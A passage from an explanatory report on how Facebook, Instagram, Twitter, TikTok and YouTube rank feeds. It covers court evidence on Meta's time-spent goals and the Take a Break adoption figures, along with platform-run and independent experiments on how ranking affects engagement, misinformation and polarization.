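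Facebook's intent is harder to establish, because a large company has many people with different aims. An employee in an internal training video gave two reasons for the 2018 change: an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them. The reported documents contradict the impression that the change was purely a sacrifice, but nothing in them suggests that Facebook set out to make people angry or that its concern for wellbeing was fake. Haugen's lawyers alleged to the Securities and Exchange Commission that Facebook had misled investors about MSI, as CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* describes.

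How well the documents show the ranking change's effects depends on the study behind each memo. The tests of the downstream change are fairly strong evidence of how ranking affected the spread of false posts. The figures on angry reactions are correlations, and the parties' reports are testimony. None of this establishes that MSI made the public more hostile. The later experiments that removed reshares from people's feeds come closer to addressing that question.

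At least at first, this was mostly means-ends decoupling. Facebook carried out its policy, but the points it assigned to interactions were a poor measure of meaningful contact. The charge is more serious from 2019. By then staff had identified the problem and proposed remedies, but the company adopted them only where they reduced MSI slightly or where the subject was especially sensitive.

### Ranking since the leak

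Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of News Feed ranking, told the Journal in 2021 that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The data scientists had been making a similar argument, though the August change he was explaining covered only political posts.

Meta has since withdrawn at least one other protection. When it announced the end of its fact-checking partnerships in January 2025, it also told ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. These penalties are separate from MSI in the ranking, but they had limited the reach of some false posts that would otherwise have ranked higher because of their high engagement.

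Meta now says that Facebook's Feed uses thousands of signals, including likes, comments and shares, to predict what each person will find most interesting. It has not published the weights it gives those signals, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook still uses the "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric in any form, or how many points a stranger's angry comment is worth today.

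## Court exhibits and testimony on time-spent goals

Haugen's documents end in May 2021. Lawsuits over children's use of social media have since made more of Meta's internal documents public, mostly about Instagram. In 2026 lawyers used these documents to challenge what Zuckerberg had told Congress about his teams' goals.

### The statement to Congress

At a House hearing on 25 March 2021, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers asked Zuckerberg whether his products were designed to keep as many people as possible on the platform for as long as possible. He called it "a common misconception" that his teams had such goals, and said he did not give the News Feed or Instagram teams "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021). He also said the company designed its algorithms to encourage meaningful social interactions. He began to explain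 what happens when a firm builds a useful product, but Rodgers cut him off.

A coalition of states sued Meta in October 2023 and quoted both remarks in its complaint, which HackerNoon has republished. Senator Marsha Blackburn disputes Zuckerberg's later Senate testimony, from January 2024, on different grounds. In *Blackburn Lays Bare Zuckerberg's 'Litany of Lies' to the American People*, a release from her office, she attacks his claim that research had not shown social media to worsen young people's mental health.

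### Goals, forecasts and metrics

A metric is a number that a firm records, such as average minutes per day. A forecast is an estimate of what that number will be. A goal is a level that the firm asks a team to reach and judges the team by. The same figure can be all three. A forecast of 46 minutes becomes a goal if managers have to explain why the average was only 43.

In February 2026 Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles, in a case that a 20-year-old woman named Kaley had brought against Meta and Google. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, compared the 2021 statement with internal documents. AAP, the Australian news agency, reports that the documents included emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to increase time spent by double-digit percentages. According to WBHM's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, another document contained a goal of increasing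 the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.

Lanier also had later documents. *Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, describes one in which Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram since 2018, wrote that the short-video feature Reels had "driven time to all-time highs". He added that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok on time spent. A 2022 document set out "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026.

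More exhibits followed in August, when four of the states took Meta to trial in Oakland. One was a 2016 email stating that Instagram's overall goal was "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. *Meta's Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), a summary of court papers by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, reports that Zuckerberg wanted teen time spent to be the "top goal of 2017". The group is a committed opponent of Meta, but the phrase closely matches the 2016 email and may come from the same discussion.

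| Date | Exhibit | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 and 2015 | Zuckerberg's emails on double-digit rises in time spent | Goal |
| About 2015 | More time on Instagram for 10-year-olds | Goal |
| 2016 and 2017 | "Teen time spent" as the overall or top goal | Goal |
| 2020 or later | Mosseri's aim of catching TikTok on time spent | Goal, though he called it a personal one |
| 2022 | Milestones of 40 minutes rising to 46 | Forecast, and possibly a goal |

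### Zuckerberg's answer

*Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (Daily Journal, 2026) gives the fullest account of Zuckerberg's reply about time-spent goals. He said that "earlier on in the company we had goals around this", but that at some point he decided he didn't want teams to have specific goals for time, and the company focused on "utility and value instead". In a deposition recorded in 2025, which a New Mexico jury watched in March 2026, he said that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and that the company had focused on other metrics since "sometime during 2017" (Lee, 2026, *'That's not what we're trying to do'*).

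He also said Meta still tracks time as a "proxy" for whether people find the product valuable, on the assumption that people do more of what is useful to them. He said this expectation is different from asking a team to get people to spend some amount of time. He disputed that the milestones were goals, saying, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." On TikTok, he said Meta was trying to make its services more valuable while measuring its progress against competitors.

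Zuckerberg's answer is reasonably consistent with the documents up to 2017. He spoke in the present tense in 2021, and the company could have dropped time-spent goals during 2017 even though one was a top goal for that year. It also accepted some loss of time spent around then. Facebook's *How We're Tackling Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2021) attributes this loss to the 2018 ranking change, although the company had first reported it for the quarter before. But anyone who heard him call time goals "a common misconception" would probably not have guessed that the company had used them until about four years earlier.

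The later documents are harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's answer, though neither proves that he misled Congress. Instagram launched Reels in August 2020, so Mosseri wrote about his stretch goal at least three years after the company had supposedly moved on from time-spent goals. A "personal" goal is not one that Zuckerberg gave him, but Mosseri ran Instagram, and staff tend to notice what the person in charge wants. It also matters whether he wrote about the goal before March 2021, because only an earlier document could bear on whether Zuckerberg's statement was true at the time.

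The milestones date from the year after the hearing. They rise from 40 minutes to 46 over three years, an increase of 15%, or a little under 5% a year, which is well below the double-digit rises in the old emails. The document is a projection, so it doesn't show that people's use grew. "Milestone" is an odd word for a neutral forecast, because it usually means a point that a project is meant to reach. The best test would be whether anyone's review, budget or plans changed when Instagram fell short of one. If none did, Zuckerberg's reading is right.

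Instagram's leaders still treated time spent as an important metric in the years when, by Zuckerberg's account, it was no longer a goal. In the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, Mosseri testified that time per person had "plateaued" at 36 minutes around mid-2018, MLex reports. A 2019 internal analysis attributed 40% of Instagram's year-over-year decline in time spent to TikTok.

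Lanier questioned the use of time spent as a proxy for value, asking whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted to it. Zuckerberg said "that can be true" but that he didn't think it applied here. That assumption needs evidence, because in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, longer sessions can leave users no better off. Time spent is a good proxy for value only if something else, such as a survey, confirms that the extra time was worthwhile.

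### When a metric works like a goal

Firms can also use a metric to reject changes, and it may then shape a product as much as a goal would. The clearest example from the trials is "Take a Break", a feature Instagram introduced in 2021. It shows a pop-up suggesting that users pause once they have been on the app for a set time. At first, users had to turn it on themselves.

George Volichenko, a data scientist, worked on Instagram's wellbeing team during his second spell at Meta, from 2022 to 2023. His team argued that a safety feature should be on by default for younger teenagers, because people are much more likely to use a setting that is already on. The team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified. He was referring to measures of how long and how often people use the products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration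 over safety feature*).

If Volichenko is right, Meta was in effect using time spent as a guardrail metric in 2022 or 2023, to protect engagement from a wellbeing feature. It could do this without any team having a goal of increasing time, so Zuckerberg's statement could be literally true even if the company turned down changes that reduced time. Volichenko's testimony bears more directly on how Meta makes trade-offs than the old emails do, because it concerns an actual conflict between a promise and engagement, well after 2017. However, it is one former employee's account, and he left because he felt the company didn't share his values. The news reports don't identify who refused or how large the expected loss was.

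Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor working on safety from 2019 to 2021. He testified that reviews and compensation for people who worked on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*. This agrees with Zuckerberg's account if Béjar was describing the years before 2015, but would contradict it if he was describing his second period, since a measure that determines someone's pay is a goal in the ordinary sense.

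Meta made Take a Break the default when it introduced Teen Accounts in late 2024. Mosseri said this made the low uptake of earlier years "entirely moot". Jason Slothouber, a lawyer for Colorado, pointed out that the states had already sued by then. Users benefited from the change, which Meta had earlier refused to make, but the timing makes it weak evidence that Meta would have accepted lower engagement without legal pressure.

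### A true figure that misled

Before the default changed, only 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break at one point, according to an internal document cited in Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). Around the launch, though, Mosseri had written in a blog post that "more than 90%" of the feature's users kept it on.

The 90% and 1.8% figures can both be correct because the first measures retention and the second measures adoption (Stanciuc, 2026, *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*). About 18 of every 1,000 teenagers used the feature, and the 90% describes only people who used it. Mosseri confirmed on the stand that parents had no way to know about the 1.8% at the time and that Meta had never disclosed it.

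Zuckerberg (2024) gave the same kind of figure in written testimony to the Senate, stating that over 90% of US teenagers were still using daily time limits "30 days after initial adoption". This doesn't show what share of teenagers had adopted the limits.

Mosseri said in his defence that Take a Break had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that it was one of many features whose effects had to add up. ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026) reports that he denied hiding safety information from the public. In a parallel case in Tennessee, a lawyer for Meta argued that silence is not deceptive unless the law requires a firm to disclose something. This argument is reasonable for unpublished research in general, but weaker for Take a Break, because Meta chose to publish a number about the feature and picked the flattering one.

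High adoption would not prove that the feature works either. Béjar called Take a Break "designed to fail", partly because it was off by default and partly because a tap dismisses it. Turning it on by default fixed only the first problem. Neither the 1.8% nor the 90% measures what matters to a teenager, which is how many minutes the reminder saves.

### TikTok's limit and YouTube's billion hours

In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on passages that Kentucky had tried to black out in its complaint against TikTok. The passages described a test of TikTok's 60-minute limit for teenagers, in which average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the complaint, a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the aim, and the company planned to judge the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust.

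TikTok introduced the limit as it had promised, but the average teenager in the test still watched for nearly twice the advertised limit. This looks like means-ends decoupling if the aim was to reduce viewing, though the tool may have worked if the aim was better publicity. TikTok objected that the complaint used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

YouTube never kept its best-known time goal secret. In 2012 the company set out to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and it made people responsible for meeting that target. It succeeded, as Cristos Goodrow recounted in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018).

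At the 2021 hearing, Representative Frank Pallone asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of YouTube's parent company, whether YouTube's recommendation algorithm was designed to encourage users to stay on the site. Pichai answered that responsibility for content was the company's "number one goal" and "trumps everything". When Pallone repeated the question, Pichai said that keeping people on the site was "not the sole goal". Pichai conceded more than Zuckerberg did, and his answer is consistent with the engineers' 2019 paper, which described a ranking system that combined engagement with satisfaction.

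### Reported prevalence and experienced harm

Meta's choice of metrics also affects how it describes harm. At the same hearing, Zuckerberg recommended that large platforms publish the prevalence of each type of harmful content, as Facebook already did every quarter. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. In his own research on Instagram, Béjar asked young people what had happened to them and got very different results. He described the gap between the two measures in an email to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, and wrote that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates".

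The difference is partly arithmetic. Suppose that one view in 10,000 is of a post about self-harm, which is a prevalence of 0.01%. A teenager who sees 1,000 posts in a week then has a chance of

**1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 9.5%**

of seeing at least one, if such posts are spread evenly. A firm could report the 0.01% and a researcher the 9.5%, and both would be right. The two approaches also count different things. Prevalence leaves out posts that upset people without breaking a rule, and a measure based on views of posts will miss an unwanted sexual message.

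An internal survey from 2021 asked 13- to 15-year-olds about a single week on the platform:

| Experience in the past week | Share |
|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 27% |
| Compared themselves negatively with others | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent content | 12.8% |
| Saw content about self-harm | 8.4% |

These figures are high for one week, but they are teenagers' own reports and don't measure how much of this the ranking system caused. A better feed might show fewer violent videos, but it would do little about messages from strangers.

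In Oakland, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from another survey. The states stressed that one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps, while Meta stressed that 41% felt positively. But Meta's human rights policy commits it to prioritising harms by severity, so the 41% can't offset the one in five. Meta would need to find out how badly the teenagers who felt worse were affected and whether it could help them.

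Béjar also testified that Meta was "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it" when it chose to. If so, a survey of the harm users experienced would have been more useful as a team's target than as a research finding. He said there were "no goals, no metrics" for detecting and checking users staff suspected of being under 13.

### From company goals to the feed

The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these exhibits from a far larger collection, and they had no reason to show the jury a document in which a team accepted less time spent for the sake of wellbeing. Mosseri complained of lawyers "taking small bits from much larger documents". The collection may also be incomplete in ways that favour Meta. Slothouber showed messages in which staff discussed legal advice to limit the data in a presentation for Mosseri because of his "litigation exposure". Mosseri said he wasn't aware of that exchange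 and had never encouraged people to bring him less information.

Meta could answer much of this by publishing Instagram's team goals for each year since 2017. The Oakland court is unlikely to resolve the question, because the judge has approved a $17.1 billion settlement between Meta and 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

None of the exhibits contains a ranking weight. The nearest thing to evidence about ranking is the testimony that Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice-president of product, gave in Tennessee in August. "Our algorithm is not tuned to maximize time spent," she said, but to "drive value for people". MLex (2026) reports that she argued long visits are bad for business, because someone who stays for 30 minutes sees fewer ads per minute, and staler ones, than someone who visits briefly.

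By her argument, each extra minute of a visit is worth less, but it can still add revenue. If the first ten minutes bring in $10 and the next twenty bring in $5, the average falls from $1 a minute to 50 cents, yet the firm earns 50% more from the longer visit. The argument does support a preference for frequent short visits over rare long ones. A firm with that preference would track how often people return, which was also among the "core metrics" Volichenko described.

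Lyons may well be right about the scoring formula, but launch decisions can also make a feed favour viewing time. To check her claim, an outsider would need to see both the formula's weights and those decisions, including the changes that Instagram tested and dropped because people spent less time on the app.

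## Experiments run by platforms or with their help

A firm that tests a ranking change learns how much the change reduces engagement and how users benefit. Platforms run such tests all the time but publish few of them. The main published examples are a study by Twitter's staff, a group of experiments that Meta ran with academics during the 2020 US election, and the results that Cunningham and colleagues compiled after their workshop with platform staff.

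### Twitter's unranked control group

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it left out a random 1% of accounts worldwide. These users kept a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. By 2020 the group included nearly two million accounts active each day. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline.

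They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set of accounts. After adjusting for the sizes of the groups,

**amplification = (reach on ranked feeds ÷ reach on chronological feeds) − 1**

so 0% means equal reach and 100% means that ranking doubled it.

The tweets came from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, and more than tripled it for some. In every country except Germany, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK, reach rose by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less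 than moderate parties in the same country, contrary to the common belief that engagement ranking favours the extremes.

Individual politicians' amplification showed no significant link to their party. This can happen even when parties' amplification differs, because a party's reach counts each person once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 10 different people on chronological feeds, so each party reaches 20. Ranking doubles every politician's reach to 20. If one party's politicians both reach the same 20 people, the party's reach stays at 20 and its amplification is 0%. If the other party's politicians reach separate audiences, its reach rises to 40 and its amplification is 100%. A firm could therefore keep a promise to treat political sides equally when amplification is measured by politician, but break it when amplification is measured by party.

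Twitter did not know why the right gained more amplification. Research Live (2021) quotes two Twitter staff, Rumman Chowdhury and Luca Belli, who called the question difficult because amplification results from "interactions between people and the platform". Parties use Twitter differently, and a formula that rewards replies may suit some styles better than others.

The control group also did not fully represent Twitter without ranking, because its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had chosen to share. The true effects are therefore probably larger than the measured ones. Twitter had also used the same experiment to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing. The study measured what people saw, not what they came to believe.

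Twitter deserves credit for publishing a result like this, and it said it hoped outside researchers would reproduce the work. They would have needed Twitter's help, because no outsider could recreate a control group of users who had gone four years without ranked timelines.

### Three changes to feeds in the 2020 election

Meta's project did measure beliefs. The company worked with 17 academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over the papers' content. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the project, acknowledges that Meta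 paid the research costs. Meta did not pay the academics.

The researchers randomly assigned consenting US adults to an ordinary feed or an altered one for three months around the November election, and surveyed them before and after the vote. In one experiment, they replaced ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. In another, they removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. In the third, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups as far down the feed as they could without leaving some people with almost nothing to see.

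Participants were not typical users. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that invitations for the reshares experiment went to 14.6 million Facebook users, and 193,880 (1.3%) consented. The final sample for the like-minded experiment was 23,377 people. Participants with ordinary feeds spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average US monthly user. The researchers weighted the survey answers to correct for such differences.

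The results for Facebook were:

| | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Down about 21% | Down about 5% | No significant change |
| Political content | Up 15% | Down nearly 20% | Slightly down |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | Up 69% | Down 31% | Down 28% (repeat posters of misinformation) |
| Uncivil content | Down 43% | Not reported in the summary | Down 11% |
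| Affective polarization | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

On Facebook, people with chronological feeds spent 37% more time than the average user, while those with ranked feeds spent 73% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the ranked group (1.37 times the average against 1.73). On Instagram, it spent about 10% less. Some of that time went to competitors, because people with chronological feeds used TikTok and YouTube more.

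None of the changes improved the feed in every respect. The chronological feed was more civil but contained more content from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares cut political news by more than half, including reliable news. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that participants whose feeds had no reshares knew less about current events. A firm that promised a "healthier" feed could argue for or against any of these changes, depending on what it meant by "healthier".

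Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that their experiment reduced the share of content from like-minded sources in what participants saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. Content from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, and neutral sources made up most of the difference. Participants also became more likely to react to, comment on or reshare the like-minded posts they still saw.

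### What the null results cover

None of the experiments significantly changed the main political attitudes studied, including affective polarization, which is the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on each of their eight main measures, and none of their 272 estimates for subgroups was significant. This is good evidence that three months of these changes had little effect on these people's politics.

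The Facebook experiments are much weaker evidence that ranking has no political effect. Participants had used Facebook for years, and a 2023 experiment on X suggests that people who switch off a ranked feed keep following the accounts it led them to (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Everyone else's feed also stayed the same, so the experiments, like Facebook's ordinary A/B tests, could not show whether ranking had made political parties more negative.

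Even leaving the platform had small effects. In another part of the project, Meta deactivated people's accounts for six weeks before the election. According to Iyer, leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, which was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. A paper published in April 2025 found that leaving Facebook improved an index of people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations. The estimate for Instagram was not significant after the same kind of correction. If leaving Facebook entirely has such small effects in six weeks, a launch test of a gentler feed is unlikely to detect any benefit to wellbeing, unless the new feed actively does people good rather than only reducing harm.

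### The dispute over emergency changes

During the experiments, Meta also changed its ordinary ranking. It introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, emergency changes meant to limit false claims of voter fraud and other dangerous posts around the election. These measures altered the control group's feed in the study of chronological feeds, but the paper on that study did not report them, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*

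Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of news links to estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. The chronological paper had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, which the table shows as a 69% increase from ranked to chronological. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ranked feed would normally have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76), roughly half the reported difference.

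That sum is only a rough guide. The two figures are based on different definitions of "untrustworthy", the emergency changes did not cover the whole experiment, and Bagchi and colleagues concede that a surge in election misinformation may have affected their estimate. But another paper from Meta's own project is consistent with it. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) tracked about a billion reshared posts and found that the spread of misinformation dropped dramatically when moderation was strictest. The academics on that paper asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them.

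The researchers who ran the chronological study stood by their process and results, and noted that they had warned against simple readings, according to Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. Their paper had said that the results might differ under another ranking system. This is a fair defence of their conduct, but readers could not have known from the paper that the ranking system had changed partway through. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told *Science* that Facebook had announced such changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, Courthouse News reports. *Science* published an editorial to add the missing context, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

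The dispute does less damage to the null results on attitudes, though these too compare a chronological feed with an unusually restrained ranked one.

The emergency measures may matter more for judging Meta's promises than the experiment they disturbed. Jackson, who helped to write a leaked congressional memo on them, describes the 12 that are public. One cut a post's distribution by Facebook's estimate of the probability that it was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60% likely to be either lost 60% of its distribution. Others demoted low-quality news publishers or posts with keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew many of the measures within weeks of the election, restored some after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and then withdrew them again. It dropped some changes to groups after an internal study found that they reduced harm but also greatly reduced the groups'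 growth. It kept at least one measure, a rule against recommending groups less than 21 days old.

Meta therefore had ranking changes that probably reduced the spread of untrustworthy news, but chose to use most of them only in an emergency. Such restraint can be justified, because demoting posts on weak suspicion also buries many harmless ones, but the reported reason in the case of the groups was growth.

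### Who chose the questions

No university could have altered the feeds of tens of thousands of people inside Facebook's app and matched the results to survey answers. Wagner called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking", but also concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer reports. Wagner says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first.

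When the papers came out, Meta publicized them as evidence in its favour. Wagner, some of the academics and officials at Science said the company was overstating or mischaracterizing some of the findings, according to Columbia Journalism Review. The academics controlled the content of their papers, but not how Meta ran its ordinary feed during the study or described the results afterwards.

None of the three experiments tested a feed ranked by what people said they valued. They removed content from the feed or ordered the feed by time. The evidence on adding a measure of value to the ranking comes from tests that platforms ran for their own purposes.

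### Ranking on quality and surveys

Platforms use quality scores as well as surveys to rank items. Paid raters, a trained model or a simple rule assign each item its score. Staff at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that quality is often lower when predicted engagement is higher, especially for political and health content. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own measure.

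Meta's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content partly because it lost many of the penalties for low quality in Facebook's ordinary ranking, along with the engagement predictions. The experiment compared chronological order with engagement ranking plus quality controls, so it provides little evidence about what engagement ranking would do alone.

If quality and engagement conflict, giving quality more weight should reduce use. The published tests suggest that it does at first. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos cost it watch time only briefly, and in two other tests the early result was also misleading:

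| Test | Early result | Later result | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to a system that had maximised clicks (2012) | Clicks fall | Retention rises | A YouTube vice-president's account |
| Facebook removes many quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years | A leaked document, then a journalist's book |

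Facebook's test is the most persuasive because it ran for two years with a randomly chosen group, and the company did not release it to make itself look good. The early gain in activity came mainly from switching off the penalties for clickbait and ad-heavy pages. A firm that relied on the usual one- or two-week launch test would have seen that gain and might have removed the penalties permanently. YouTube's examples support the same conclusion, but the company chose which ones to share, and it had less reason to publicise a test in which quality permanently reduced viewing time.

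There is weaker evidence that surveys help keep users. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey predictions was associated with better long-term retention, while others were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence that using surveys improves retention. There is better evidence that surveys and similar feedback change what people see. In 2020, Facebook began using predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. In 2022, it used people's dismissals of posts to predict what they would dislike. Ratings of posts as worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

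Broader benefits were rare. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the meaningful social interactions change and found no difference in general wellbeing compared with a group that had gone six months without it. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not measurably improve wellbeing. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works": a firm can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers far more easily than it can make teenagers happier.

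A more recent experiment, partly funded by Google's Jigsaw unit, measured how alternative feeds affected use of Facebook, Reddit and X. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, which promoted posts that might ease political division or added reliable news. Over six months, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Affective polarization fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations, but participants also reported more negative experiences. The extension worked only on desktop computers.

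### The price of a promise

How much a platform loses by keeping a promise depends heavily on the promise. Abandoning engagement predictions altogether leads to large losses. Besides the 21% loss in Meta's experiment, people in Twitter's unranked control group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, years after the experiment began. Demoting clickbait or tabloid videos led to a loss of about half a percent for a few weeks, which later gains seem to have offset.

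Some changes fall between these extremes. Removing reshares, for example, cut time on Facebook by about 5%. In April 2020 Zuckerberg had been unwilling to extend a much milder limit on reshares if it materially reduced the MSI metric. That limit would probably have reduced time on Facebook by less than 5%, but MSI could have fallen more because it counted reshares directly.

Short tests can underestimate how much use a platform would lose by switching to a chronological feed, and overestimate how much it would lose by ranking for quality. In an earlier Facebook trial of a partly chronological feed, time spent was down only 3% after ten days but was still falling when the trial ended. The loss might also differ if the ranking changed for everyone, because publishers would adapt and people could no longer see posts that others had found through the old ranking.

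If ranking by quality raises retention, a firm has a commercial reason to adopt it, whether or not it has promised to. The harder cases are changes that help users or the public but still reduce engagement after a year or two. Firms have probably tested such changes, but they have little reason to publish the results.

Platforms can also offer a costly change as an option rather than the default. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Defaults can matter even more than that figure suggests. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

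## Independent experiments on live feeds

Several research teams have studied or altered real people's feeds without the platforms' help, mostly with a browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to their web browser. An extension can copy the posts that a platform sends, or reorder, hide and add posts before the volunteer sees them. Researchers can therefore test a ranking that no platform offers, and measure both how it affects volunteers and whether they use the platform less.

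### What people thought of the posts Twitter chose

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American Twitter users to judge their own feeds. In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking had picked for each person, and the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

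| Ranked posts compared with the newest posts | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| The same, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| The same, political posts only | −0.18 |

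If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that a post picked at random from the ranked feed is angrier than one picked at random from the newest-first feed about 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed. Yet participants liked its posts only slightly better overall, and liked its political posts less. This comes close to a direct test of Musk's aim that people not regret the time they spend on Twitter, though he had owned the company for less than four months at the time. The formula that Twitter published a few weeks later had no term for users' answers to a question like the one participants were asked.

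Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person, using the ten posts that the person most wanted to see from the same twenty or so. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking, and posts by political opponents were rarer. A firm that ranked posts by what people say they want could therefore keep a promise to respect users' wishes while making their feeds more one-sided.

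A small change seemed to avoid this problem. People could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", which left many posts tied. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

These simulated feeds are weak evidence about a real feed, because Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of the posts in the pool. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find civil ones by opponents that people would welcome. As in Twitter's own study, the chronological comparison also understates the effects of ranking, because people follow accounts they found through ranked feeds, and people who post learn to write what ranks well.

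Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what their feeds show them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users in autumn 2024 and had a language model label the values expressed in each post, such as tradition or caring. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with the users' own stated values (0.30 on average). The values that X's ranking promoted correlated slightly negatively with users' stated values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

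People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies hardly did, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values. The 2023 formula gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, so people who replied to argue could have been shown more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally. They had 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If replies made up 6.8% of those, as they did of engagement in general, the finding about replies rests on about 65 replies.

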